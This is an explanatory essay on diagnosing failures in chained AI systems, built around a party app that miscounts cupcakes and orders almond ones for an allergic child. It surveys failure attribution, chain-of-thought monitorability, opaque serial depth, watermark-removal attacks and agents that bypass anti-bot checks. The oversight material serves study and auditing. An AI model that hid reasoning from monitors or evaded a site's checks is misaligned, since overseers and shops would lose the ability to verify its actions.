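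The test has to begin before the agent acts on the error. If the agent has already put 16 cupcakes in the basket, editing the list to say 15 leaves a correct list and a wrong basket, a situation that never existed. The developer would need to start again from a point before the basket was filled.

Shah describes a variation in which nobody has to write a corrected step. The program reruns the step many times with the same model, runs the rest of the chain after each attempt and records how often the result is bad. Suppose, as before, that the vision model gives the correct count, 15, a probability of 40%. Redoing step 3 a hundred times would produce about 40 correct counts. Redoing only step 4 would produce an order for 16 every time, because the list is already fixed.

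Redoing step 1 would also change the count in many runs, because the later steps would produce a new picture and a new count. To avoid blaming step 1, Shah picks the latest step at which another attempt still makes a statistically clear difference. For the miscount, this correctly identifies step 3.

This method could mislead in the almond case. If only some of the bakery's iced cupcakes contain nuts, redoing step 4 would sometimes produce a safe order by luck. The method would then identify the agent's choice of product as the mistake, and the developer might spend a week improving how the agent shops. The words "no nuts" are missing from the list in every rerun, so someone has to think of adding them to discover that they would have helped.

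Two faults can also cause a failure only in combination. Imagine a different party app with two safeguards, passing on the allergy and checking the ingredients, either of which would prevent the almond order. Suppose each safeguard independently fails in 30% of fresh attempts, and both failed in this run. Redoing one step cuts the chance of a bad order from 100% to 30%, a reduction of 70 percentage points. Redoing both cuts it to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, a reduction of 91 points. Adding the two separate reductions would give 140 points, which is more than the actual reduction from redoing both.

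The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages a step's contribution over every possible order of redoing the steps. Here, redoing a step first removes 70 points, and redoing it second removes the remaining 21. Each step's average is 45.5 points, and the two shares add up to 91. Shah's program recovered almost exactly this split in an artificial test with a known answer, giving the two steps 0.44 and 0.45.

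That is encouraging for the calculation, but Shah tested it only on artificial cases. The method also doesn't cover tools with real effects. A hundred reruns of step 4 would order 1,600 cupcakes, so the developer would need a mock bakery that returns the same products and prices as the original.

### How often automated methods find the step

Reruns are slow and costly, and most methods of *failure attribution* (working out which step caused a bad result) instead have a model read the trace. The standard test since 2025 has been Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Experts labelled each run with the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. According to Shah, the best method in the original study identified the decisive step in about 14% of runs.

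*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, the method with the best step-level results in the paper's comparison of October 2026. EMFA works backwards from the visible failure through the steps that supplied information to it. A model then follows the same path forwards and marks where an error appeared, spread or disappeared. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents keep trying without making progress. It selects up to four suspected steps and asks a model which correction would have prevented the failure.

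The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the two parts of Who&When. The first has 58 runs from a hand-built team of agents, and the second has 126 runs from teams that an algorithm assembled.

| Method | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Assembled: agent | Assembled: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| One model reads the whole record at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
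| CHIEF, the previous best at finding steps | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

Reading the whole record at once did worse than chance at finding the wrong step in the second group. EMFA does much better, but it still picks the wrong step in half of those runs and in two-thirds of the runs in the first group. Its lead over CHIEF in the first group amounts to two runs out of 58, and some of the rival methods' scores come from their own papers, so the order of the top methods is uncertain. EMFA's last stage also only predicts how the corrected run would go, without rerunning the agents.

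Chen and colleagues let their AI investigator test the steps it suspected by rerunning the system, but this improved its accuracy at finding the faulty step only slightly. When the investigator knew the correct answer to the original task, accuracy was 30.3% from reading alone and 33.3% with reruns. Without that answer, accuracy was 26.1% from reading alone and 27.6% with reruns. Perhaps the reruns could only help when the faulty step was already among those the investigator suspected.

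Some of the remaining error may arise because a failure doesn't always have one clearly wrong step. The experts who labelled Chen and colleagues' runs agreed only moderately well on the step at first, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also used a different rule from Who&When, blaming a later step if its job was to catch the error and it failed to. Under that rule, adding a faulty allergy checker to the party app would move the blame from the list to the checker, even though the list would be no better than before. And the current app loses the allergy information even if every model does its job. That fault is in the app's design, and a method that must name one agent and one step can't describe it very well.

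A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, avoids arguments about the label by creating the failures. Its developers replayed the first part of a successful run exactly, inserted one error and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, they kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure. This gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause, some involving images and video. Errors that researchers insert may be easier or harder to find than those that agents make on their own.

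### When the error began in a picture

*Fine-MFA*, by Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes the case closest to the miscount. At step 26, an agent filling in a reimbursement form misread grade B on a worksheet as grade A. It therefore applied the full allowance instead of 80% at step 75 and entered too large an amount at step 83. Someone starting from the wrong amount would have to go back 58 steps, to step 25, to find the screenshot that explains it.

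The researchers asked five models to diagnose 270 failures like this, in which agents worked with computer screens or controlled simulated robots. The best combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with tools for searching the record, scored 39 out of 100 for locating the original error, even with partial credit for near misses, and 76 for supporting its diagnosis with evidence. The record supported most of its statements about how the error had spread, but the model rarely identified the same sequence of steps as the human annotators. GPT-5.6 Sol also helped grade the explanations, which may have worked in its favour. A developer could easily trust such a diagnosis too much, because it cites real evidence and may still name the wrong step.

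Removing all the images lowered the score for identifying the type of error by 6.7 points in failures that required visual evidence, but made almost no difference in failures that the text could explain. An app that deletes its images to save space would therefore mainly make it harder to identify errors that involve images.

Even a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a repair. Zhao, Gu and colleagues gave five models the annotators' diagnosis and let them try to recover. The models succeeded in about 31% of cases with a basic diagnosis and 32% with a detailed one. Detail helped somewhat more where visual evidence mattered, raising success from 32.8% to 35.3%.

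### Asking the model why

Smith asked the agent about the eggs, as most people would. But the agent could give a plausible reason, such as a misread line, even if the real reason wasn't in its input.

Researchers call a stated reason *faithful* to the degree that it matches what produced the output. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter definition to the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The model's internal numbers must represent the content of a reasoning step, and that representation must help cause the answer. *Monitorability* is a separate property, which means that a particular observer, human or machine, can use the text to detect something of interest more accurately than a simple baseline.

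In one of their two studies, the observer failed despite some evidence that the reasoning mattered. A model examined computer code for security flaws. When the researchers removed a pattern in its internal numbers associated with identifying a flaw, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. Three OpenAI models then judged the analyses, with access to the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. They matched the human grade in 42% of cases, while always choosing the most common grade would have matched it in 53%. In one case, all three accepted a confident account of an overflow that couldn't occur.

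The other study found the reverse. The researchers added a false claim that an expert supported a wrong answer, and the model sometimes switched to that answer. An observing model correctly identified whether the answer had changed in all 22 test cases, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the written reasoning added nothing measurable. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for this behaviour inside the model failed. The reasoning mentioned the expert in 73% of the selected cases, but this doesn't show that the mention reflected how the claim had influenced the answer.

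These studies were fairly small and used open models. Li and colleagues expect newer models to be better observers, but a better observer would not make the reasoning faithful. It might succeed by checking the answer against other evidence.

For the birthday order, that kind of checking is often enough. Suppose the vision model's reasoning read "three rows of five and one at the back, 16 in total". The developer could look at the picture, see nothing at the back and know the count is wrong. It wouldn't matter to the parent whether the sentence describes what happened inside the model, though it would matter to somebody trying to improve the model.

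How much of a model's reasoning a developer can store depends on the supplier. OpenAI's first reasoning models, in 2024, returned none of their reasoning through its service for developers. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were offering summaries for their main reasoning models, while DeepSeek returned the full text. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can save all of its reasoning. Suppliers can change what they return with each release, so a trace should record whether it contains the full reasoning or a summary.

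Li and colleagues warn that a summary of the reasoning may drop hesitation and self-correction, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. For example, the full text might read "15, or possibly 16 if that is another one behind the flag", while the summary might read "counted 16 cupcakes". An explanation written for the user afterwards, like the one Smith received about his list, is even further from the original computation.

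### Opaque serial depth

Written reasoning can limit how much a model does out of sight, even when that reasoning is unfaithful. A text model processes its input through a series of layers, each of which depends on the result of the one before, and then produces a piece of text. Any longer line of thought has to continue from that text. *Opaque serial depth* measures the longest stretch of this step-by-step computation that passes through nothing a person could read. In an ordinary text model, it is roughly proportional to the number of layers.

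Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the measure, which requires deciding what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting an intermediate result as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if later changes haven't turned it into a code for something else. Text, computer code, structured data and pictures can all qualify, but a model's raw internal numbers don't.

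The rule lets a developer calculate a model's depth before training, from its design and training plan. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That is some reassurance about the design, but little about whether a particular model's reasoning is clear or honest, because the measure is designed to exclude most of what happens in later training, and text can still count even if it becomes almost unreadable.

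When models in a chain exchange something readable, such as text or pictures, each hand-off ends one hidden stretch and starts another, so the longest stretch is the largest of the models' separate opaque depths. If they exchange raw internal numbers instead, the longest stretch can grow to the sum of those depths. For three models in sequence with opaque depths of 100, 150 and 120, the longest stretch is 150 with readable hand-offs and can reach 370 with raw ones.

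Readable hand-offs help a developer narrow down which part of the chain contains a fault. The picture shows 15 cupcakes and the list gives 16, so the miscount happened between them, and the developer can tell this without understanding how the vision model works inside. In a chain of 20 steps with a checkable hand-off after each, a developer could start in the middle and keep halving the range, finding the first bad output in about five checks. This works only if the error stays visible after it appears and the person checking can recognise it. Language models following a similar procedure on Who&When found the right step in only 7% of the hand-built runs and 17% of the others.

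### Hand-offs in raw internal numbers

Writing everything as text takes time and loses information. Two research methods from late 2025 try to avoid this. As a text model reads, it stores lists of numbers for each piece of text in a cache, which it uses to produce the next piece. Cache-to-Cache uses a small trained network to convert one model's cache into a form another model can use, then combines it with the second model's own cache. In LatentMAS, agents built on the same model work in internal numbers and pass the stored results along. Only the last agent has to write an answer in words.

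In the birthday order, the first model's internal numbers might have carried the allergy to the agent, which a picture and a short list could not do. But the developer could not confirm that by looking at the numbers. If almond cupcakes arrived anyway, the trace might contain the parent's message, several files of numbers and a receipt. Sending the agent the words "no nuts" would convey the same requirement and leave a record that anyone can check.

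A developer could still save each step's internal numbers, replace those from one step with numbers from a successful run, and see whether the result changed. That might locate the faulty step without explaining what was wrong with it. Tools that translate internal numbers into words may help too, though SUBTEXT's hidden slots proved hard to read.

### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind has measured what happens when a text model, DiffusionGemma, passes internal numbers between its own stages. Somewhat like an image generator, the model starts with a block of random pieces of text and repeatedly revises the whole block until it becomes an answer. After each revision, it passes on the current draft, which a person can read, and internal numbers that reflect which pieces of text the model rates as likely in each position.

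*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares the opaque serial depth of DiffusionGemma with that of Gemma 4, the ordinary model it was adapted from. If the material passed between revisions counts as unreadable, DiffusionGemma's depth is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times Gemma 4's 21,235. The figure drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's, if that material counts as readable. The larger figure assumes 48 revisions, but the model normally needs 12 to 16, so its usual depth would be about a third of 608,016.

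The researchers then tested whether the numbers were readable by letting each position pass on only pieces of text with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming, so it had not needed the other information in the numbers. Most of the remaining candidates (more than 85% even after the first revision) were guesses at the final text or at something close by. In separate tests, observers could detect what had influenced DiffusionGemma's answers about as well as they could for Gemma 4.

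This result supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma, but it depends on the model's design, in which the calculation pulls the internal numbers towards those that represent actual words. Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or heavy training that rewards only correct final answers, could make the numbers much harder to read. Cache-to-Cache and LatentMAS would need their own version of the test, which would force the hand-off through a few readable words and check whether performance falls.

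DiffusionGemma's final text can also leave out something the answer depended on. In one experiment, researchers asked it to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs, it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the following numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold". A developer who saved the draft after every revision would see the 3, which is missing from the finished answer.

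## What each company in the chain can see

A trace usually covers only what happens inside the company that keeps it. The party app's developer can store every word that passes between its own models and still have no record from the bakery's kitchen. If the developer rents the app's image generator from another company and runs the other models itself, five parties take part in the birthday order.

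| Party | What it sees | What it controls | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Their own message, the picture, the £74 total | The wording of the request | The rewritten description, the list, the product the agent chose |
| Assistant provider (the party app) | The message, the description, the picture, the list, the bakery's replies | What each step receives, and what the app stores and shows | How the image generator works inside, the bakery's recipe |
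| Image-model provider | The description and the finished picture | The image generator and its filters | The parent's message, the £80, the fact that an agent will buy what the picture shows |
| Shop (the bakery) | An order for 16 iced cupcakes, the delivery address, its own recipe | Its products, its allergen information, its questions at checkout | "No nuts", the picture, the number of children |
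| Payment firm | The amount, the payee, the card | Whether the payment goes through | What the parent asked for |

Information about the allergy reached the image-model provider because the description in step 1 mentioned "nut-free cupcakes". The provider could do nothing useful with it, and the bakery, which could have used it, never received it.

A real order would probably involve more companies. The image-model provider might rent its computers, and the bakery might run its shop on another company's platform. Outsiders often can't find out who these suppliers are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the evidence on such business relationships relatively underdeveloped.

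### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term *accountability horizon* for the limit of what a company can see along its supply chain. This limit depends on the company's position in the chain. The bakery can identify the app that sent the order, but not the image-model provider behind it. The image-model provider deals with the app and has no contact with the parent or the bakery. The app can see more of the chain than either of the other two companies.

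Each company in a chain can also give a model standing instructions that the other companies can't see. *Position is Power* (2025) examines these instructions, called system prompts, which the model receives before any user's message. The party app's developer might therefore send the image service a carefully written description without knowing that the service rewrites it again, as OpenAI's service did with prompts for DALL-E 3.

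*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why companies further down a supply chain may not learn of risks. A supplier may keep a risk to itself, most likely for commercial confidentiality. It may not realise that it has created one. Or the risk may arise only when several companies' technologies work together. The almond case fits the third reason best. A contract that obliged every supplier to report known dangers would have produced no warning, because the image-model provider had nothing to report and the bakery sells almond cupcakes openly.

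### Component and stakeholder cascades

Neumann and Singh call the build-up of effects along such a chain a *cascade*. Their components include models, safety filters, stored preferences, system prompts and databases. An auditor studies the *component cascade* by following the data and working out how each component changed it, and the *stakeholder cascade* by working out who controls each component and who can see it.

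A component may add information, change how a model processes its input, bring in details about the user, block something, or change the format. It can also do more than one of these. The party app's list changes the format from picture to text and, less obviously, filters out allergy information because it has no field for it.

The paper's main example is an imagined chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database supplies the employee's recent messages about project deadlines and late-night work. An outside AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. The employer's server then passes a crisis plan and the background to an open-weight model, whose weights (internal numbers) anyone can download. That model writes a therapeutic reply. The employee's remark about a stressful moment is now a high-priority case with a formal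 report on file.

The database made the remark look more serious, and the classifier reduced everything to a yes or no, so the last model had little reason to treat the remark as a sign of an ordinary bad day. Each stakeholder may also see only part of the chain. The classifier's supplier may not know that a "yes" leads to a formal report, the employer may not know what produced the "yes", and the employee may see only a kind reply.

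According to Neumann and Singh, most audits would struggle with a case like this. Some test a model without any database or classifier around it. Others test the finished application from outside, which may reveal a bad result but not which combination of components caused it.

The paper relies on an illustration and doesn't measure how often cascades do harm. An outside test could also reveal more than the paper's argument suggests. Without access to any of the models, a tester could ask the party app for a nut-free party and find almond cupcakes in the basket. But the tester would have to think of allergies, and Neumann and Singh point out that developers typically test the uses they expect. The result also wouldn't show which company should fix the fault.

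They call unintended failures "inevitable" once several components interact in ways that nobody can fully observe. That seems too strong for a fixed chain of four steps, which a developer can test from end to end. The claim is more convincing for a self-assembled chain, where an agent may choose a service its developer has never heard of.

### Why open weights leave the gaps between components

When companies can't see inside one another's models, publishing the weights solves only part of the problem. Neumann and Singh accept that it helps an auditor examine a model, but the software around the model can still be closed, and so can every other company's part of the chain.

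In the chatbot example, the open-weight model comes last, so someone who understood it perfectly could explain how it turned a crisis plan into a reply, but not why the outside service had flagged a crisis. Likewise, if the party app replaced its image generator with an open one, the bakery would still receive an order for 16 iced cupcakes with no mention of nuts.

Open weights help more when the fault is inside one step. If the vision model is open, the developer can keep the exact version that miscounted, run it again on the stored picture and read the probabilities it gave to 15 and 16.

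Models described as open often lack other parts that an investigator would want. None of the 16 notable open releases compared in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Some research models do come with their weights, data and training software. Even then, a user can't in practice confirm that the published data produced the published weights, as Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues explain in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026). Running today's leading training processes twice gives different weights, and very few organisations could afford to repeat the training.

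A customer of a closed model has to trust the supplier about more things, including that it is running the model it advertised and that later updates won't change how the model behaves. The customer can send test questions and compare the answers over time, which may reveal a change but not its cause.

### Companies that cannot explain a bought-in model

The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Ghost in the machine* (2023) contains an early warning about services built on another company's model. A service provider that doesn't know how the model works, or what data it learned from, can't tell a customer why the model produced a particular answer. The model's developer may not know how the provider uses it. The Council adds that long supply chains make it hard for consumers to find the responsible company and claim compensation.

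The Council's example was Klarna, a payments and shopping company that had announced plans to use ChatGPT for personal product recommendations. If the recommendations were flawed or the ranking was skewed, consumers and enforcement agencies would need data to assess the effect, including some from OpenAI. The Council found it "entirely plausible" that a service without such information shouldn't be on the market.

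Skewed recommendations are a good example because each suggestion can look reasonable by itself. But an outsider such as an enforcement agency could test for bias by moving products around on the page, as Allouah, Besbes and colleagues did in their mock store, and seeing whether the assistant's choices changed. The test would show how large the bias was, though probably not where it came from.

The Council's argument applies well to the miscount, which the party app's developer couldn't explain if the vision model came from a supplier. It doesn't excuse the developer from explaining the almonds, because "We didn't tell the bakery about the allergy" is a complete explanation and requires no knowledge of anybody's training data.

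### What developers disclose

Two public indexes measure how much AI companies disclose. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They searched public documents for 45 pieces of information about each agent and asked the developers for corrections.

| What the index found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
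| Summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool calls | 6 |
| No documented default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| Support for watermarking the media it generates | 3 |
| No published results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |

In the safety category, 135 of 240 entries had no public information. According to the project's website, AI Agent Index (2025), only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. A test of the underlying model cannot replace this evaluation because it doesn't cover the hand-offs.

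The other index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers the companies that make the models. It scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

All 13 companies publish a log of changes to their model. But at least six, including Amazon, Meta and Midjourney, don't disclose how they number and retire versions, so a developer building a chain may have trouble confirming that it is using the version it tested. Seven companies disclose which other models theirs derives from. Six, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and design.

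Midjourney was the only company in the index whose assessed model produces pictures. It disclosed nothing that counted in the index about the data or computing behind its model, and it was the only company that published no evaluation of its model's abilities. The entries for Google and OpenAI covered models that produce text. The index is therefore of little help in choosing a supplier for step 2.

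The average score was 58 a year earlier, but the drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became, because 55 of the 100 questions were new, only nine stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made some stricter. There is better evidence of a real decline in transparency. Some companies withheld facts they had published before, and according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all scored in the bottom half even though they release their models' weights, according to the same page.

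Both indexes count only public information, so they may miss what a supplier tells a paying customer in private. They may also miss public information that is hard to find. When Wan, Klyman and colleagues had an AI agent search for information on six companies, it found something the human team had missed on an average of 13 questions per company. Both indexes describe 2025, so neither covers Google's Tasks or ChatGPT Wallet.

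### Signed records inside a picture file

When a picture, video or sound file passes from one company to another, a record of its history can travel inside it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for these records. A C2PA record can name the program that made the file, list later edits such as cropping, and identify the source files used. Each source file can bring its own earlier record, so someone may be able to trace a picture back through several programs.

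The program that writes the record computes a hash of the picture and signs the record together with that hash. If someone attaches the record to a different picture, the hashes won't match. For the birthday table, the record could show which company's image generator made the picture and when. It wouldn't normally include the parent's message, although the standard lets companies add their own fields.

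Removing a record is much easier than forging one. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and a website may discard the record when compressing an upload. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description.

### Hidden watermarks

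A hidden watermark is part of the picture rather than attached to it. Google's SynthID, for example, changes the pixels in ways that people can't see but a matching detector can find. Google designed the watermark to survive common edits such as cropping, filters and compression.

SynthID uses neural networks, but a much simpler scheme shows why a watermark can survive some damage. Suppose a program secretly divides a picture's pixels at random into two equal groups. It raises the brightness of one group by 1 and lowers the other by 1, on a scale from 0 to 255, which nobody would notice. The detector, which has the secret division, compares the average brightness of the two groups. The averages differ by about 2 in a marked picture and by about 0 in an unmarked one.

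Chance also produces small differences. If brightness typically varies by σ from pixel to pixel and the picture has N pixels, the standard error of the difference is about 2σ/√N. With σ = 50 and a million pixels, that is 0.1, so a difference of 2 is 20 times what chance would typically produce. If somebody crops the picture to 10,000 pixels, the standard error rises to 1. The mark is then only twice the typical chance difference, which is weak evidence. (The detector would also have to work out which part of the original it was looking at.)

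Deliberate attacks are harder for watermarks to withstand. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Xuandong Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that adds noise to marked pictures and has a generative model restore them. The attack removed watermarks made by four methods that alter individual pixels, and the pictures still looked good. Marks that change a picture's overall composition held up better. But Kassis and Hengartner (2025) attacked those as well in *UnMarker*, without access to the detector, and cut the best detection rate to 43%. Both papers mainly concern published research methods, so their results don't directly give a failure rate for SynthID.

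Nobody in the birthday order wants to remove a watermark, so the more likely hazards are resizing and compression. A good watermark has a fair chance of surviving both.

### From a labelled picture to an unlabelled list

When the vision model turns the picture into a list, the C2PA record stays in the picture file. The watermark is also left behind, because the list has no pixels to hold it. The chain loses both at this step, even if the record is intact and the watermark is perfect.

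Text watermarks wouldn't help much here. They work by slightly favouring certain words where several would do, and the detector looks for that preference over a long passage. A three-word product description offers very few such choices, and the program can't change 16 to another number to leave a mark.

The app could instead copy the picture's hash into the list. Anyone with both the list and the picture could then check which picture the list came from, and could again find the C2PA record. That would help an investigator looking into the miscount. The bakery would learn only that an AI system had made a picture of some cupcakes. This has no bearing on the almonds, because the labels record how content was made and the parent's instruction was about what to buy.

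Labels would be more useful if the parent had sent the bakery the picture itself and asked for a matching cake. The baker would then know from the label that the cake in the picture might never have existed, and that a real one might not stand up.

### How an agent identifies itself to a shop

An agent can also identify itself to a shop through the *User-Agent string*, a line of text that web requests normally include to name the program that sent them. Any program can put any name there, but a shop can check the claim more easily if the agent's company publishes the ranges of internet addresses its agents use. Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of seven out of 30 agents publish both a stable name and address ranges. Six of the 30 use a name like the Chrome browser's and connect from home or local addresses, which makes them look like a person browsing.

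OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs each request it sends to a website, and the website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. This makes the agent harder to impersonate than if it only gave its name. At the end of 2025, it was the only agent in the index that signed its requests.

If the signature is valid, the shop learns that the request came from ChatGPT Agent and that nobody has altered the signed parts. It doesn't learn what the user asked for or whether the agent understood it. In the birthday order, the bakery would learn even less from a signature, because the access token already identifies the app and the parent's account. Signatures are more useful when an agent clicks through a shop's ordinary web pages.

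Shops benefit from knowing when a customer is using an AI agent. According to the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 (2026), agents that don't identify themselves complicate fraud detection and make it harder to establish who was responsible when something goes wrong. A bakery that recognised an agent could also ask it about allergies in a form that software can answer, in case a note on the page wasn't enough.

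An agent that identifies itself is easy to block. According to Staufer and colleagues, Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Another developer, Browser Use, markets its agent as able to bypass anti-bot systems and browse "like a human." As long as shops block agents that identify themselves, developers have a reason not to identify theirs.

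Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user, and are therefore free to ignore a website's list of what automated programs should leave alone. The comparison is partly right, since a person sent to buy cupcakes doesn't have to say who sent them. But that person could probably answer if the baker asked about allergies, and the birthday agent could not have.

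### Reasons not to share everything

There are good reasons not to send every company the full record of an order, though doing so would be simple. The card company doesn't need to know about the child's allergy, even though the bakery does. The parent's message also contains the £80 limit, and a shop that knows a customer will pay £80 has less reason to charge £74.

Companies also have secrets to protect. The bakery may not want to publish its recipe, and the app's developer may have spent months writing instructions that a competitor could easily copy.

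Disclosure can create security problems too. Neumann and Singh note that an attacker who sees the safety rules in a system prompt could design a way around them. Zingg and colleagues add that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safety training, and that the developer has no simple and reliable way to repair a weakness once somebody finds it. Publishing training data also creates legal risks, because anyone can search it for personal information or copyrighted work, and developers have responded by publishing less of it.

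Some companies rely on these arguments more than they need to. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index describe how they protect their models' weights from theft. Anthropic and Google are among them, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan, Klyman and colleagues think companies can disclose these protections with little or no loss of security. One company declined to take part because it considered this sort of transparency inappropriate for firms that serve businesses, yet the three highest scorers all focus on business customers.

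### Sharing only the fields a recipient needs

Neumann and Singh suggest that selective disclosure could balance oversight against these risks, but they don't describe how it would work. For the birthday order, the app could give each party only the information its job requires.

| Recipient | Information it needs | Information it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Image-model provider | What the picture should look like | The allergy, the budget |
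| Bakery | Foods to exclude, quantity, delivery details | The budget, the picture, the full message |
| Payment firm | Amount, payee, any limit it has to enforce | The allergy, the party |
| Parent | Product name, allergens, price | The full recipe |

The image-model provider would get less information than in the original chain, and the bakery would get more. The bakery would also have to send allergen information back, which it could do without revealing how much butter it uses.

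Signing a record makes it harder to share only part of it, because the recipient normally needs the whole record to check the signature. *Selective disclosure* uses hashes to solve this problem. Suppose the app's record has four fields: the foods to exclude, the budget, the number of children and the original message. For each field, the app generates a long random value, called a *salt*, and computes a hash of the salt and the field together. It then signs the list of four hashes.

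The bakery receives the signed list, the field "exclude: peanuts, tree nuts" and the salt for that field. It hashes the field with the salt and looks for the result in the list. A match shows that the field belonged to the record the app signed. The bakery can learn almost nothing from the other three hashes. If the app had hashed the fields without salts, the bakery could hash "budget: £70", "budget: £75" and so on until one matched. The SD-JWT standard works this way.

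The method protects the fields that the app holds back, but someone has to decide which fields to send. An app that never recorded the allergy could produce a valid record without it, just as a signed mandate can leave out a condition. A developer who didn't expect the bakery to need the allergy field would not reveal it.

The bakery is in a better position to notice, because it knows that it sells food with nuts in it. It could refuse any agent's order that leaves the allergy field empty, while still accepting "none" as an answer. The party app would then need an answer before it could buy anything, and the parent's first message already contained one.

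## What human approval catches

The parent could have stopped the almond cupcakes if given the right information in time, and so could the bakery. The app could ask the parent to decide at every step, at the final basket, before the agent starts, or after it has paid. The times in this table are rough guesses for the birthday order.

| When the parent decides | What the parent would need to see | Could they catch the miscount? | Could they catch the almonds? | Time |
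|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | Description, picture, list, product page, basket, payment | Yes, by counting the cupcakes in the picture | Yes, if the product page mentions nuts | Six screens, about two minutes |
| At the final basket | Product name, allergens, quantity, price | Only with the picture alongside | Yes, if the basket mentions nuts | About 20 seconds |
| Before the agent starts | A form for budget, quantity and allergies | No, but they could set the quantity themselves | They could rule them out, if the bakery supplies allergen data | About a minute, reusable |
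| After the purchase | A receipt with the product name, allergens and a deadline for cancelling | Yes, but it hardly matters by then | Yes, if they read it before the party | About 20 seconds, plus any cancellation |

Checking every step gives the parent the most chances to catch the allergy, but the problem is harder to notice at some steps than at others. The list reads "cupcakes, white icing, 16", which looks fine unless the parent notices that "no nuts" is missing. The problem is easier to spot on the product page, where the word "almond" appears.

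Limits work differently because the parent sets them before any mistake occurs. The £80 limit did not prevent either error. A limit of 12 cupcakes would have made the miscount irrelevant, and a family could record an allergy once and apply it to every order.

Reviewing the order afterwards suits mistakes that somebody can undo. If the app's last message had said "iced almond cupcakes", the parent could have cancelled before the bakery started baking, or thrown the cupcakes away and lost £74, but a refund can't reverse an allergic reaction. A quarter of consumers would stop using an agent if its purchases were hard to dispute, according to the payments company Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce 2026*.

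### The AI Chains study

Splitting a task into steps can make a system clearer if people can see and change what passes from one step to the next. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) built an interface that showed a series of text-model calls as connected boxes. Users could run one step at a time, edit its output before the next step received it, and rearrange the steps.

The researchers asked each of 20 people either to turn blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly paragraph with suggestions or to make at least ten English and French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Each person did the task twice, once with the chain and once with a single text box connected to the same model, for up to 25 minutes each time. The researchers varied the order. In the feedback task, the chain listed the presentation's problems, suggested improvements for each, and combined the suggestions into a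 paragraph.

| Average rating out of 7 | Chain | Single text box |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Control | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Help in thinking through the task | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Match between the result and the goal | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Two raters who didn't know which interface had produced which result preferred the chain's results 85% and 80% of the time. With the text box, people often deleted the model's answer and tried again, while with the chain they mostly corrected what the model had written. People making flashcards often removed topics unrelated to travel, such as education, before the model wrote sentences about them, but the parent had no chance to correct the list of cupcakes.

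In the experiment, the chain both split up the task and displayed the steps. No group used the same chain with its steps hidden, so some of the improvement in quality may have come from the splitting alone. Splitting alone is less likely to explain the transparency ratings, since a chain with hidden steps would look much like a single text box.

The benefit also depended on people reading the steps. The participants had a half-hour tutorial and had come to the study to work on text. Even so, nine found the chains more complex and harder to learn, and four were unsure how a change would affect the final result. One said the text box might be easier for speed, but "if I want to do it with precision, I prefer the Chaining structure". A parent ordering cupcakes through the party app may well prefer speed, and the app's readable hand-offs don't help a parent who never sees them.

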